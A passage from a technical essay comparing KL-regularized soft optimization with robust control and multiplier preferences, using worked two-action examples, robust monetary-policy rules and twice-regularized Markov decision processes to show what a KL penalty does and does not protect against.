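Against the 62/38 policy, the adversary may cut A's reward by at most 0.219 and must raise B's by at least 0.281. The worst case for the agent is a change of exactly these amounts, which leaves both rewards at 1.781. The set of Brekelmans and colleagues has the same worst case but is larger. Any errors that meet the separate limits also meet the KL limit, because π0(a) exp(Δr(a)) is then at most π(a) for each action, and the probabilities π(a) sum to 1. The original reward meets the KL limit but not the separate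 limits, because it leaves B at 1.5. The separate limits exclude the original reward whenever the policy differs from π0, because the agent then takes some action less often than π0 does, and that action's reward must be raised.

Readers comparing the two papers should use Derman and colleagues' interval. Brekelmans and colleagues reproduce it with the direction reversed, and under their own sign convention the reversed interval would allow unlimited cuts to the reward.

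Derman and colleagues remark that the larger set may lead to more conservative solutions when a program solves the problem only approximately. The larger set can't make exact solutions more conservative, because each policy has the same worst case in both sets.

The separate limits also depend on the policy. Suppose A and B are both worth 2, so the agent has underrated B by 0.5. This reward is in the set for the 62/38 policy, which requires a raise to B of at least 0.281, but not in the set for an 80/20 policy, which requires at least 0.916, even though the reward error is the same. Brekelmans and colleagues' set contains this reward whatever the agent does. They write the set with a subscript π, but the KL condition contains only π0 and β.

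Decision theorists normally fix the set before the agent chooses, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min rule. Derman and colleagues describe the usual robust problem in the same way. The agent receives an uncertainty set, whose size reflects how much confidence the estimates deserve, and then looks for the policy with the best worst case. Such a set represents what somebody knows about possible errors, which doesn't depend on the policy the agent is considering.

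If the set may change with the policy, robustness also becomes too easy to prove. For example, a rule could impose a penalty of 10 for taking A exactly 70% of the time and no penalty otherwise. If each policy's set contains every reward function under which that policy earns at least its penalized value, the worst case in the set equals the penalized value, so this arbitrary rule counts as robust. A fixed set can't produce this penalty, because the maximum of linear functions is always convex and this penalty isn't.

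The difference also matters for explaining why the agent randomizes. If each reward may be up to 1 too high, regardless of the other reward or the policy, the adversary cuts both by 1 and the agent takes A. Derman and colleagues prove that when the limits are fixed and separate, there is always a deterministic best policy. They note that their limits for entropy are also separate, and that the agent can randomize only because those limits depend on the policy. In the fixed KL set, the agent randomizes because the adversary must raise one action's reward to cut another's.

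Some sets depend on the policy in a milder way. In tasks with many steps, Eysenbach and Levine average the limit over the states the agent visits, so the adversary can concentrate its changes where the agent goes. This dependence disappears when there is only a single decision, and their worked examples use a smaller set with the same limit at every step. Brekelmans and colleagues find that when the penalty applies to visits and uses an α-divergence other than KL, the limit also depends on the agent's visits, and the original reward may fall outside it.

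### How large an error fits?

Even a fixed set that contains the original reward may be too small to include the errors a designer has in mind. The KL limit keeps the cut to any one action below the cap of (1/β) log(1/π0(a)), which the adversary can approach only by raising the other rewards without limit. A smaller cut needs a smaller raise, and how small depends heavily on π0. Suppose the agent has overrated one action by 0.5, β is 1, and the adversary raises all other actions equally:

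| Reference probability of the overrated action | Largest possible cut | Raise needed on every other action for a cut of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | impossible |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.046 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 0.075 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 6.908 | 0.0006 |

For an action that π0 takes once in a thousand times, the offsetting raise is negligible, and even a cut of 5 needs a raise of only 0.16. The guarantee covers large errors on rare actions but only very small ones on common actions, so a KL penalty toward ordinary behavior gives almost no formal protection against a reward function that overrates ordinary behavior.

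When several actions share an error, their combined reference probability determines the cap. Suppose a reward model overrates flattering answers, and one answer in a hundred from the reference language model is flattering. Any particular flattering answer may be extremely unlikely, so a cap computed from its own probability would be very large. But if the reward model overrates all of them equally, the set allows a cut of at most 4.6/β. Quoting the cap for a single answer would therefore greatly overstate how much overrating the penalty can handle.

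Lowering β loosens both the cap and the trade-off. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. At β = 0.1, its boundary is nearly a straight line, with a slope equal to minus the ratio of the reference probabilities, so with a 50/50 reference the adversary can offset a cut to one reward with a raise of nearly the same size to the other. In the two-action example, cutting A by 1 requires raising B by 1.11 at β = 0.1, but is impossible at β = 1. As β grows, the boundary bends into a right angle at the original reward.

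### What can the choices reveal?

An observer might hope to identify the set by watching the agent. Economists face this problem with people, whose choices often vary even when the options stay the same. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study agents who choose probabilities p(x) for the items on a menu so as to maximize

Σ [u(x)p(x) − c(p(x))]

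where u is the utility of an item and c is a convex cost. Setting c(p) = (1/β) p log p gives logit choice, which is the softmax rule with a uniform reference policy.

They show that this behavior can come from ambiguity about the agent's own utility. The agent receives u(x) + ε(x) from item x but doesn't know ε. An imagined opponent, Nature, chooses ε after seeing the probabilities, and the agent maximizes

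min over ε of { Σ p(x)[u(x) + ε(x)] + Σ φ(ε(x)) }

The formula adapts the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, with Nature changing the utilities instead of the probabilities of events. For logit choice, Nature's cost is

φ(ε) = γ exp(−ε/γ)

with γ = 1/β. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best reply of ε(x) = −γ log p(x). Since ε is −Δr, this is the entropy adversary again. Nature adds 0.474 to A and 0.974 to B, and because it gives the larger bonus to the item the agent takes less often, the agent has a reason to spread its choices.

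The same choices can arise without an opponent. In a *random utility* model, the agent's tastes fluctuate, and it takes whichever item is best at the moment it chooses. If the fluctuations are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) with scale 1/β, the choices are exactly logit. If the fluctuations also average zero, the average fluctuation in A's utility when the agent takes A is 0.474, and the average in B's utility when it takes B is 0.974. These averages equal Nature's bonuses, although here the agent knows its utility whenever it chooses.

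A different cost function can reverse the direction of the errors while barely changing the choices. With c(p) = p², the agent takes A 62.5% of the time and Nature's best reply is −2p(x), which is always a cut. The explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Probability of A | Change to A | Change to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, uniform π0, β = 1 | 62.2% | −0.219 | +0.281 |
| Entropy bonus, or Nature's cost for logit | 62.2% | +0.474 | +0.974 |
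| Gumbel shocks, average when chosen | 62.2% | +0.474 | +0.974 |
| Quadratic cost p² | 62.5% | −1.250 | −0.750 |

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich record of choices from many menus determines u and c, except that one can still add a constant to u, multiply both functions by the same positive number, and add any term of the form kp + d to c. The probabilities on a menu sum to 1, so the term kp contributes the same total whatever the agent does. But it lowers Nature's reply by k for every item. In the two-action example, setting k = log 2 turns the entropy adversary into the KL adversary. So no amount of choice data can reveal k, which determines whether the set contains the original reward.

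Because of the common multiplier, an agent's choices don't determine the size of the errors. An agent whose rewards differ by 5 with β = 0.1 makes the same choices as one whose rewards differ by 0.5 with β = 1, but the errors in its feasible set are ten times as large. An agent that values A and B equally also takes A 62% of the time if its reference policy is 62/38.

Choices from several menus can reveal the shape of the cost. When the menu has only A and B, the agent takes A 1.65 times as often as B under logit and 1.67 times as often under the quadratic cost, so an observer could hardly tell the two cost functions apart. Adding a third action worth 2, the same as A, makes them easy to distinguish, because the ratio stays at 1.65 under logit but rises to 2.5 under the quadratic cost.

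Such tests can also rule out some random-utility models. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with normally distributed shocks, in which the agent first chooses among two good items and one poor one, then among one good item and six poor ones. The probability of choosing a particular good item rises from 45.3% to 45.7%, while that of choosing a particular poor item falls from 9.5% to 9.0%. No cost function of their type permits this, because both probabilities would have to be higher in the menu with weaker competition. The differences are about half a percentage point, so an observer would need tens of thousands of choices from each menu to detect them. Conversely, some cost functions produce choices that no random-utility model can match. For logit choice, the two kinds of model give identical probabilities.

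Other kinds of behavior are more informative. Fudenberg and colleagues describe experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who offered people the same choice several times in a row and told them it would repeat. A large majority still chose different options, typically explaining that they didn't know which was best, and 29% chose to pay for a coin flip. Someone who knows what they want at that moment has no reason to pay for a coin flip, so the result counts against fluctuating tastes. Ambiguity about payoffs fits the result better, but fear of regret would also explain it, and Fudenberg and colleagues offer that as another interpretation of their formula.

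An agent's preferences between menus could reveal the missing constant. Adding a third action worth 0 to the two-action example raises the menu's value from 2.474 to 2.555 under the entropy objective, so the agent would give up a little reward to have an option it will seldom use. Under a KL penalty with a uniform reference over whatever is on the menu, adding the same action lowers the value from 1.781 to 1.456, so the agent would give up some reward to keep it off. Both agents choose with the same probabilities once the menu is set.

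## Testing a comparison with Hansen–Sargent robustness

A soft optimizer and an agent with Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences have similar formulas, so it is tempting to assume that a KL penalty on behavior protects against a wrong world model. Ortega and Lee include Hansen and Sargent's robust control in their short history of the KL-regularized objective. The similarity has a mathematical basis. For any probability distribution q and function f,

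log E_q[exp(f)] = max over m of { E_m[f] − KL(m‖q) }

For the soft optimizer, q is π0, f is βr, and the distribution m that attains the maximum is the agent's policy. For the multiplier agent, q is p0, f is −u/θ, and m is the adversary's worst-case model. Matching the two formulas term by term therefore pairs the soft optimizer with the multiplier agent's adversary.

| | Soft optimizer | Multiplier agent |
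|---|---|---|
| The KL term compares | policy with π0 | distorted model with p0 |
| Who chooses the distribution | the agent | the adversary |
| Probability shifts toward | high rewards | low payoffs |
| What the adversary changes | rewards of actions | probabilities of states |
| Effect of a larger KL coefficient | behavior closer to π0 | more trust in p0 |

The right-hand column also describes some current work in reinforcement learning. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the expected value of the next state with −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηV)], where the expectation is over the model's predictions of the next state. This is the multiplier formula with η = 1/θ, applied to the world's transitions rather than the agent's actions.

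### The reversed sign

Setting θ = −1/β turns the multiplier formula, −θ log E_p0[exp(−u/θ)], into (1/β) log E_p0[exp(βu)]. This is the soft optimizer's value when π0 and r replace p0 and u. Because the penalty weight θ is now negative, the adversary's minimization becomes a maximization.

In the two-action example, suppose we read π0 as a belief that chance will pick A or B with equal probability. The mean reward is then 1.75. A multiplier agent with θ = 1 would value this lottery at 1.719, while the soft optimizer's formula gives 1.781. On this reading, the soft optimizer is optimistic because it values a lottery above its mean.

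*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) classifies an agent as risk-seeking and optimistic when β is positive, and as risk-averse and pessimistic when β is negative. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) makes the same distinction for costs instead of rewards, so the optimistic agent there minimizes over distributions. Applying those cost formulas to rewards without changing the sign mislabels the soft optimizer as risk-averse.

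The charge of optimism doesn't damage the reward interpretation, because π0 is not a belief under that interpretation. The agent's beliefs are in p0, which it uses undistorted to calculate A's mean of 2. The extra 0.031 is what the agent gains by taking the better action more often, minus the penalty, so it isn't optimistic to expect it.

Ortega and Lee explain the sign similarly, treating β as a measure of how far the agent controls the choice. When β is near zero, the agent has no influence and the choice follows π0. A large positive β describes a cooperative chooser, who wants what the agent wants, and a large negative β describes an adversarial one. The soft optimizer's chooser is cooperative because it is the agent itself. The adversary they derive for a positive β puts costs on the actions instead of choosing among them.

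Optimism becomes an error if the agent applies the formula to things it can't control. Ortega and Lee define the KL-regularized objective over "realizations", which are pairs of an action and an observation. The two-action example has four such pairs, each with a reference probability of 1/4. An agent that tilted all four toward high payoffs at β = 1 would take A 86% of the time and act as if A's good state had a probability of 98.2%. The multiplier adversary applies the same tilt in the opposite direction and gives that state a probability of 1.8%. A designer who penalizes whole trajectories has to make sure that the optimization changes the agent's choices but not the state probabilities.

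One agent can also use a negative sign for the states and a positive sign for the actions. With both coefficients at 1, it values A at 0.675 and B at 1.5, so under the softmax rule it takes A 30.5% of the time. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) combines the two mechanisms in training language models. A Hansen–Sargent adversary distorts the distribution of possible rewards for each answer, while a separate KL penalty keeps the policy near its reference. The paper uses β for both coefficients but notes that they "play distinct roles and need not coincide."

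A shared coefficient would be awkward to tune, because raising it strengthens the pull to π0 but weakens the adversary. In the two-action example, an agent with both coefficients at 0.1 almost always takes B. With both at 10, it takes A 50.8% of the time, close to the reference policy. Neither setting protects strongly against both kinds of ambiguity, so a designer who wants both protections must set the coefficients separately.

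### Changing the spread

The quickest way to tell the two kinds of agent apart is to change the spread of an action's payoffs without changing their mean. Suppose A pays 2 in both states instead of 4 in one and 0 in the other. The soft optimizer still takes A 62.2% of the time. The multiplier agent with θ = 1 previously valued A at 0.675 and avoided it, but now values it at 2 and always chooses it.

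Smaller changes show the same contrast. Here the multiplier agent must choose A or B without mixing:

| A's payoffs in the two states | Multiplier value of A | Multiplier agent's choice | Soft optimizer's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.000 | A | 62.2% |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.880 | A | 62.2% |
| 3 and 1 | 1.566 | A | 62.2% |
| 3.5 and 0.5 | 1.145 | B | 62.2% |
| 4 and 0 | 0.675 | B | 62.2% |

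The multiplier agent switches when A's payoffs are about 3.09 and 0.91. The soft optimizer doesn't respond to any of these changes because it uses only each action's mean payoff.

The KL-regularized value does depend on the variance of rewards across actions drawn from π0, but this variance raises the value. Ortega and Lee say that the value is sensitive to higher moments, and for small β it is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. In the example, rewards of 2 and 1.5 have a variance of 0.0625, which adds about 0.031 to the mean of 1.75. A wider spread of rewards helps an agent that can choose among the actions. The multiplier formula instead subtracts a term for the variance of one action's payoffs across states, which the agent cannot choose.

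This difference matters for an agent that needs to avoid rare disasters. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* has a theorem on how badly entropy bonuses can worsen the worst outcomes. The theorem covers bonuses for varied states as well as varied actions, so rewarding the agent for visiting more states doesn't remove the problem.

The test has to keep the mean reward fixed, not the mean amount of money or some other raw outcome. If the reward function is already risk-averse, a wider spread of money around the same mean lowers the mean reward, and a soft optimizer will respond to that. The test should preferably vary the final payoff, after the agent's last decision. If the agent observes the variation earlier, it can adapt, which changes the problem as well as the spread.

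A response to spread doesn't prove that an agent distrusts its model, since an ordinary risk-averse agent would respond too. Separating the two explanations requires the earlier comparison with a coin whose probabilities the agent trusts. A lack of response is more conclusive, because an agent that treats a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0 identically isn't guarding against a wrong probability for the good state.

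### Two reasons to randomize

Both agents can have a reason to randomize, which seems to support the comparison. If the multiplier agent takes A with probability a, its average payoff is 1.5 + 2.5a in the good state and 1.5 − 1.5a in the bad one. If the adversary sees this mixture but must choose the state probabilities before the agent draws an action, the worst-case odds on the good state are exp(−4a) at θ = 1.

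At the best mixture, the adversary sets the probability of the good state at 0.375, as it did earlier when it had to move first. The odds of the good state are then 0.6, so the agent takes A with probability a = −log(0.6)/4, or about 12.8% of the time. The mixture is worth 1.532, compared with 1.5 for B alone.

This gain disappears if the adversary can choose after seeing the draw. Whenever the agent draws A, the adversary lowers the good state's probability to 1.8%, so the mixture is worth 0.675a + 1.5(1 − a), which is highest at a = 0.

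Economists have argued about the same issue since Howard Raiffa criticized ambiguity aversion in 1961. A bettor facing Ellsberg's unknown urn can flip a fair coin to choose between red and black. This gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which seems to remove any reason to prefer the known urn. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing of the randomization is crucial. If the bettor flips the coin before the state of the world is settled, the flip provides a hedge only beforehand, because the bettor then holds a bet on one color. Flipping it after the state is settled can provide a hedge afterwards too.

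The agent may also fail to carry out its own mixture. Once the multiplier agent has drawn A, it could evaluate A again with a new adversary, find that it is worth only 0.675, and switch to B. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2016) studies ambiguity-averse agents that follow through on the best plan when it is deterministic but not always when it is random. Bade also notes that if such agents followed through on every plan that was optimal at the start, they would behave indistinguishably from Bayesians. A programmed policy can commit to the draw, but a system that replans after each step may abandon it.

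The soft optimizer's randomness also depends on the order of moves. If its adversary could move after seeing the draw, the agent would do best by always taking A, which guarantees 1.307, compared with 0.807 for B. Both agents therefore stop randomizing under this order of moves, but they choose different actions.

The resemblance breaks down further if we change how the actions' payoffs are related. If we replace B with an opposite bet that pays 0 in the good state and 4 in the bad one, both actions have a mean of 2, and both agents mix them equally. The multiplier agent does so because the mixture has an average payoff of 2 in each state, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities.

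If a second copy of A replaces the opposite bet, with rewards of 4 and 0 in the same states as the original, the soft optimizer still mixes equally and its regularized value is still 2. For the multiplier agent, every mixture is now worth 0.675, so randomizing has no benefit. Randomizing helps that agent only when the actions do well in different states. The soft optimizer's mixing doesn't depend on this, because its formula uses each action's mean reward but not which states produce it.

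### Where extra caution leads

When the KL terms have little effect on the outcome, both agents maximize expected reward. For the multiplier agent this requires a large θ, but for the soft optimizer it requires a large β and therefore a small coefficient, 1/β. Giving both agents the same coefficient sends them in opposite directions:

| Coefficient on the KL term (θ or 1/β) | Multiplier agent's probability of A, with a committed mixture | Soft optimizer's probability of A |
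|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 12.8% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

The two policies are almost the same at a coefficient of 4, but the other rows show that this is a coincidence. An observer with only that row might wrongly conclude that the agents follow the same principle.

The multiplier agent chooses B in the limit of strong distrust, because B has the best payoff in its worst state. The soft optimizer instead copies π0 in the limit of a strong policy penalty. If π0 takes A 99% of the time, then the soft optimizer does too, however badly A performs under a pessimistic model, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether π0 is safe.

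Soft optimization can preserve behavior that is bad under every model. Suppose we add an action D with reward −10 in both states, and π0 takes D 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. With β = 0.1, the soft optimizer takes D 73.5% of the time. The multiplier agent does not take D at any value of θ, because A and B have higher rewards than D in both states, so no change in the states' probabilities could make D the better choice.

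The best defense of the soft optimizer is that the reward function may be wrong. If π0 records the habits of competent people, their frequent choice of D may be a reason to suspect that −10 is wrong. This is a sensible reason to stay close to π0, but it depends on where π0 came from. The KL formula penalizes departures from π0 in the same way whether π0 came from competent people or a thoughtless program.

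### When robustness calls for stronger action

Central banking gives clear examples of robust control pushing an agent away from cautious behavior. Economists often describe a bank's policy by how much it changes the interest rate in response to inflation and to the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at full capacity. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, calculated these responses for a two-equation model of the US economy:

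| Policy rule | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's 1993 benchmark | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimal rule if the model is right | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Robust rule, H∞ criterion | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Robust rule, l1 criterion | 4.80 | 3.33 |

The H∞ criterion protects a quadratic measure of performance against the worst combination of shocks and model errors of a given total size. The l1 criterion limits the largest error at any moment and minimizes the largest deviation. Onatski and Stock also calculated a family of "minimum entropy" rules ranging from the ordinary optimal rule to the H∞ rule. These rules solve the same problem as Whittle's risk-sensitive control, so they correspond to multiplier preferences with different values of θ. As distrust of the model increases, the recommended response to a one-point rise in inflation grows from 2.71 points toward 6.42.

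The response is stronger because the worst case combines an unstable economy with weak monetary policy. If inflation can grow without limit and the interest rate has little effect on it, a small rate adjustment is riskier than a large one. A large adjustment makes the economy more volatile if the original model is right, but limits the loss if the model is wrong.

Under a stronger penalty, a soft optimizer with Taylor's rule as π0 would move from the optimal rule back toward Taylor's coefficients of 1.50 and 0.50, away from both robust rules. For a given reward, raising 1/β never increases the KL divergence of its policy from π0, whereas raising distrust of the model can move an agent arbitrarily far from its usual behavior.

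Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, found stronger robust responses in a different model, where businesses and households base their decisions on what they expect the central bank to do. Only the values of the model's parameters are uncertain, and they lie within known ranges. The bank guards against the parameter values that let shocks do the most damage by putting more weight on stabilizing inflation and output, and less on keeping the interest rate steady.

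Robust control is not always aggressive. When Onatski and Stock limited the adversary to errors in the model's equations, the most robust rule had responses of only 3.2 and 2.3. When they allowed errors only in the links between inflation and output, the responses were 3.0 and 1.73. With fixed linear errors, the policies were even less aggressive. The robust response depends on which errors the adversary can use, and the H∞ result partly reflects an adversary who can produce the worst case with shocks alone.

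Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, argues that the direction depends on asymmetries in the problem. Suppose a bank wants to offset a disturbance of 1, and each unit of policy offsets an unknown amount. If a unit of policy certainly offset 1, the bank would use one unit. Without a probability distribution for the effect, the robust choice is one divided by the midpoint of its possible range, as long as the effect can't be zero or negative:

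| Possible effect of one unit of policy | Robust amount of policy |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 1.18 |
| −0.2 to 2 | 0 |

The bank acts less strongly when it mainly fears that policy may be too powerful, and more strongly when it fears that policy may be too weak. It does nothing if the effect could have the wrong sign. Barlevy also considers a bank that doesn't know how long disturbances last. This robust bank acts more strongly, because underreacting to a persistent disturbance does more harm than overreacting to a brief one.

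Barlevy shows that an agent that assigns probabilities and minimizes its expected loss would often adjust in the same direction as a robust agent would. We therefore can't tell whether an agent is robust from whether it acts gradually or aggressively. Vansteenberghe (2026) likewise concludes in the survey *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* that the effect of uncertainty depends on what each calculation holds fixed. Economists still haven't settled whether uncertainty generally calls for a weaker or a stronger response.

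For the comparison with soft optimization, one clear example of an aggressive robust rule is enough to show that protecting against a wrong world model can require moving away from π0. A designer might avoid this conflict by using a rule like Onatski and Stock's as π0 and then adding a KL penalty. That agent could be robust to model errors, but its robustness would come from the calculation that produced π0.

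### What data can rule out

The earlier method set θ according to how easily a statistician could tell the worst-case model from p0. This works because both models predict data. For example, Christensen estimated a worst-case model of US consumption growth in which very bad outcomes are much more likely during downturns than in good times. Consumption records can provide evidence for or against such a model.

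Setting β in the same way, by comparing the soft optimizer's policy with π0, would base it on how easily someone could identify which policy was acting. In the two-action example, the policies take A 62.2% and 50% of the time, respectively. A statistician who saw ten actions and had to decide which policy produced them would be wrong about 34% of the time on average, and about 11% of the time with a hundred actions. These error rates give no evidence about whether A's reward is too high.

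Suppose we record a million actions from π0 but none of their rewards. Because π0 is fixed, the record has the same probability whether A and B are worth 2 and 1.5 or are both worth 1.781, so even a longer record couldn't be evidence for one reward function over the other. Unlike p0 in Hansen and Sargent's setting, which is a claim about the world that data may contradict, π0 is a rule for choosing actions and doesn't specify what they are worth.

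Data about rewards can test a reward perturbation. In a common model of human comparisons, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward of A minus that of B. Under the original rewards, people would prefer A 62.2% of the time, and under the adversary's rewards, 50%. The statistician's error rates are again 34% after ten observations and 11% after a hundred, but these observations are evidence about rewards.

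Even this test can't determine β. The worst-case reward for a softmax policy makes every action equally good, so it predicts 50% for each comparison whether β is 0.1, 1 or 10. A hundred comparisons therefore provide the same evidence against this reward at every β. But with multiplier preferences, raising θ moves the worst-case model closer to p0 and makes it harder to reject.

Direct ratings don't repair the analogy either. They could detect changes in the level of both rewards, which comparisons miss. But the adversary always has to close the same gap of 0.5 between A and B, and β determines only how it divides the change:

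| β | Cut to A | Raise to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.431 |

The total change stays at 0.5 while the feasible set grows much larger as β falls. The designer can therefore learn little about how large a set they need by testing this single worst-case reward. They need evidence about the reward errors themselves, including errors on actions that π0 rarely takes.

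Records of π0 could be informative if they come from people who usually choose what is better for them. An even split between A and B would then suggest that the two are about equally good, and the adversary's reward would look more plausible than the original. But this inference assumes something about how those people choose that the KL objective doesn't include. That assumption would be hard to defend for a language model whose answers mainly reflect how often similar text appeared in its training data.

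## Converting one kind of uncertainty into the other

Whether an error concerns the reward or the world depends partly on what the designer counts as the world. The coding agent that wrongly thought its user wanted shorter code made an error about the reward. But what the user wants is also a fact about the user, so in a model that includes the user's wishes, the same mistake is a wrong belief about the world. A designer can also treat a wrong belief about where an action leads as a wrong reward for taking it. Both conversions are legitimate, but a KL penalty on one kind of uncertainty usually doesn't become a KL penalty on the other.

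### Putting the reward into the world model

Suppose a hidden state h determines which reward function on a list is the true one. Action a then has reward r(a) − Δr_h(a). The agent knows this reward for every combination of a and h, so it is uncertain only about h, and the adversary changes the probability of each hidden state instead of the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* uses this kind of construction.

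If the adversary chooses a distribution m over the hidden states, the agent loses E_π[D], where D(a) is the average error for action a under m. To reproduce the soft optimizer, the list has to include every error in the feasible set, and the adversary has to face this cost:

c(m) = 0 if E_π0[exp(βD)] ≤ 1, and infinite otherwise

This is the max-min case of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's variational preferences. The adversary can assign probability 1 to any hidden state whose error is feasible, without penalty. The formulation uses no reference probabilities for the hidden states.

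Multiplier preferences do need reference probabilities, p0(h). The value of a policy is then

E_π[r] − θ log E_p0[exp(E_π[Δr_h]/θ)]

The second term is a penalty on the policy, but its form depends on p0. In the two-action example with θ = 1, different beliefs about the reward errors give different policies:

| Reference distribution of the errors | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| A off by 1 in either direction, B known | 54.9% |
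| A off by 0.5 in either direction, B known | 100% |
| A and B off by independent normal errors, standard deviation 1 | 75.0% |
| For comparison: KL penalty on the policy, β = 1 | 62.2% |

In the second row the agent never takes B, but a soft optimizer would still sometimes take B if π0 does. Any finite list of errors has the same problem. The errors are bounded, so if A's lead is large enough, A is better in every hidden state and no distortion of the probabilities can make B worth taking.

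There is an exception, though an odd one. The Landau distribution is a skewed bell curve that physicists use for the energy that charged particles lose in thin layers of material. A variable L with this distribution satisfies E[exp(−sL)] = s^s for every positive s. Suppose the true reward of each action is r(a) + σ log π0(a) + σL, with an independent draw of L for each action. Putting this into the multiplier formula gives

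E_π[r] − σ KL(π‖π0) + σ log(θ/σ)

This is the soft optimizer's objective with 1/β = σ, plus a constant. So a multiplier agent can behave exactly like a soft optimizer, but 1/β then measures the spread of the reward errors in the reference model. The distrust parameter θ affects only the constant, so the agent makes the same choices however much it trusts p0. The Landau distribution also has an infinite mean, so every action has an infinite expected reward under p0, and it is hard to see why anyone would hold p0 as their best single model.

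Eysenbach and Levine describe a version of the hidden-state conversion for multi-step problems. They append the reward to the agent's observation, so that a change in the reward becomes a change in the dynamics, and conclude that the two kinds of robustness are then equivalent. This covers reward errors only if the designer has already included them in the reference model by treating the reward as random. If the model gives an action a reward of 2 with certainty, a true reward of 1.5 has probability zero, and neither a KL adversary nor the one in their theorem can raise that probability.

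### Turning a wrong transition into a wrong reward

The opposite conversion uses the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose the agent believes the transition kernel is P, but it is really m. Let V be the value function of the agent's policy under m. Then define a cut to the reward of each action:

Δr(s, a) = γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − m(s′|s, a)] V(s′)

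Subtracting this cut from the reward and computing the next step with P gives the same total as leaving the reward alone and computing the next step with m, so the policy has the same value in every state either way. The agent still visits different states under the two kernels.

The cut depends on how much the next states' values differ. If they are all equal, the cut is zero however wrong P is. When the adversary incurs a penalty of θ per unit of KL divergence, the net cut with no discounting is the average of the next states' values under P minus their multiplier value. In the two-action example, we can treat the good and bad states as the next states, with values of 4 and 0 after A. At θ = 1, the net cut to A is 2 − 0.675 = 1.325, and the net cut to B is zero. The KL reward adversary with β = 1 can cut A by at most 0.693, and only by raising B.

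The soft optimizer's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over. Its 62/38 policy should earn at least 1.781 under every reward in its feasible set, but a wrong probability for the good state has these effects:

| True probability of the good state | Equivalent cut to A | What the 62/38 policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.811 |
| 48.8% | 0.049 | 1.781 |
| 37.5% | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 16.9% | 1.325 | 0.986 |
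| 1.8% | 1.928 | 0.611 |

An error of slightly more than one percentage point is enough to lower the policy to its floor. In the fourth row, A is worth 0.675, which is the multiplier agent's valuation at θ = 1, and the policy earns just over half the amount given by the reward guarantee.

A simpler way to make a soft optimizer act like an agent that is uncertain about its model is to build that agent's policy into the reward. Eysenbach and Levine point out that an agent with an entropy bonus will copy any policy π* if its reward is log π*. When the multiplier agent is allowed to randomize, it takes A 12.8% of the time, so a soft optimizer would do the same if B's reward exceeded A's by 1.92. But someone has to solve the robust problem to find π* before they can write this reward, so the soft optimizer adds no robustness of its own.

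### Twice-regularized problems

Derman and colleagues turned the Bellman conversion into a practical method. They let the adversary change the rewards in each state by a vector of length at most α_r and the transition probabilities by one of length at most α_P, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. The worst-case value of a policy then satisfies

v(s) = E_π[r + γv(s′)] − α_r‖π_s‖ − γα_P‖v‖‖π_s‖

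Here π_s lists the action probabilities in state s, v lists the values of all states, and the double bars denote length. The first penalty is the one for reward uncertainty described earlier, and the second comes from transition uncertainty. The effect of changing a transition probability is proportional to how often the agent takes the action and to the value of the next state, so the adversary can lower the agent's value by at most the product of the lengths of π_s and v. Derman and colleagues call problems with both terms *twice regularized*.

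The second term is flawed because it lets the adversary choose probabilities that don't sum to one, as Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*. The adversary can then remove probability, which hurts the agent even if all next states are equally good. When they require the changes to sum to zero, a measure of the spread of v replaces its length. With the same sum-of-squares limit, this measure is the length of v after subtracting its mean. Two next states worth 4 and 0 have a length of 4 and a spread of 2.83. If they are worth 104 and 100, the length grows to 144 but the spread is still 2.83, as it should be, because a given change in the probabilities does the same damage in both cases.

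If the adversary is instead limited by the sum of absolute changes in probability, the spread is half the gap between the best and worst values. Moving 12.5 percentage points from A's good state to its bad one changes the probabilities by 0.25 in total. Half the gap is 2, so the cut is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and A is worth 1.5 as before.

Kumar and colleagues also show how far a policy penalty can go toward covering transitions. When the adversary has a shared budget for all the actions in a state, the whole penalty is

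(α_r + γα_P × spread of v) × (a norm of π_s)

So the agent guards against wrong transitions with the same kind of penalty that it uses against wrong rewards. The coefficient of this penalty depends on the spread of future values, whereas an ordinary KL penalty has a fixed coefficient. With a limit on absolute changes, the norm is the largest action probability, and the best policy splits its probability equally among the top few actions, like a quantilizer with a uniform reference policy. With a limit on squared changes, an action's probability rises linearly with its advantage above a threshold, as it does under a chi-squared penalty.

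The method's clearest benefit is speed. Derman and colleagues compared three planners on a five-by-five grid:

| Task | No robustness | Twice regularized | Worst case solved at every update |
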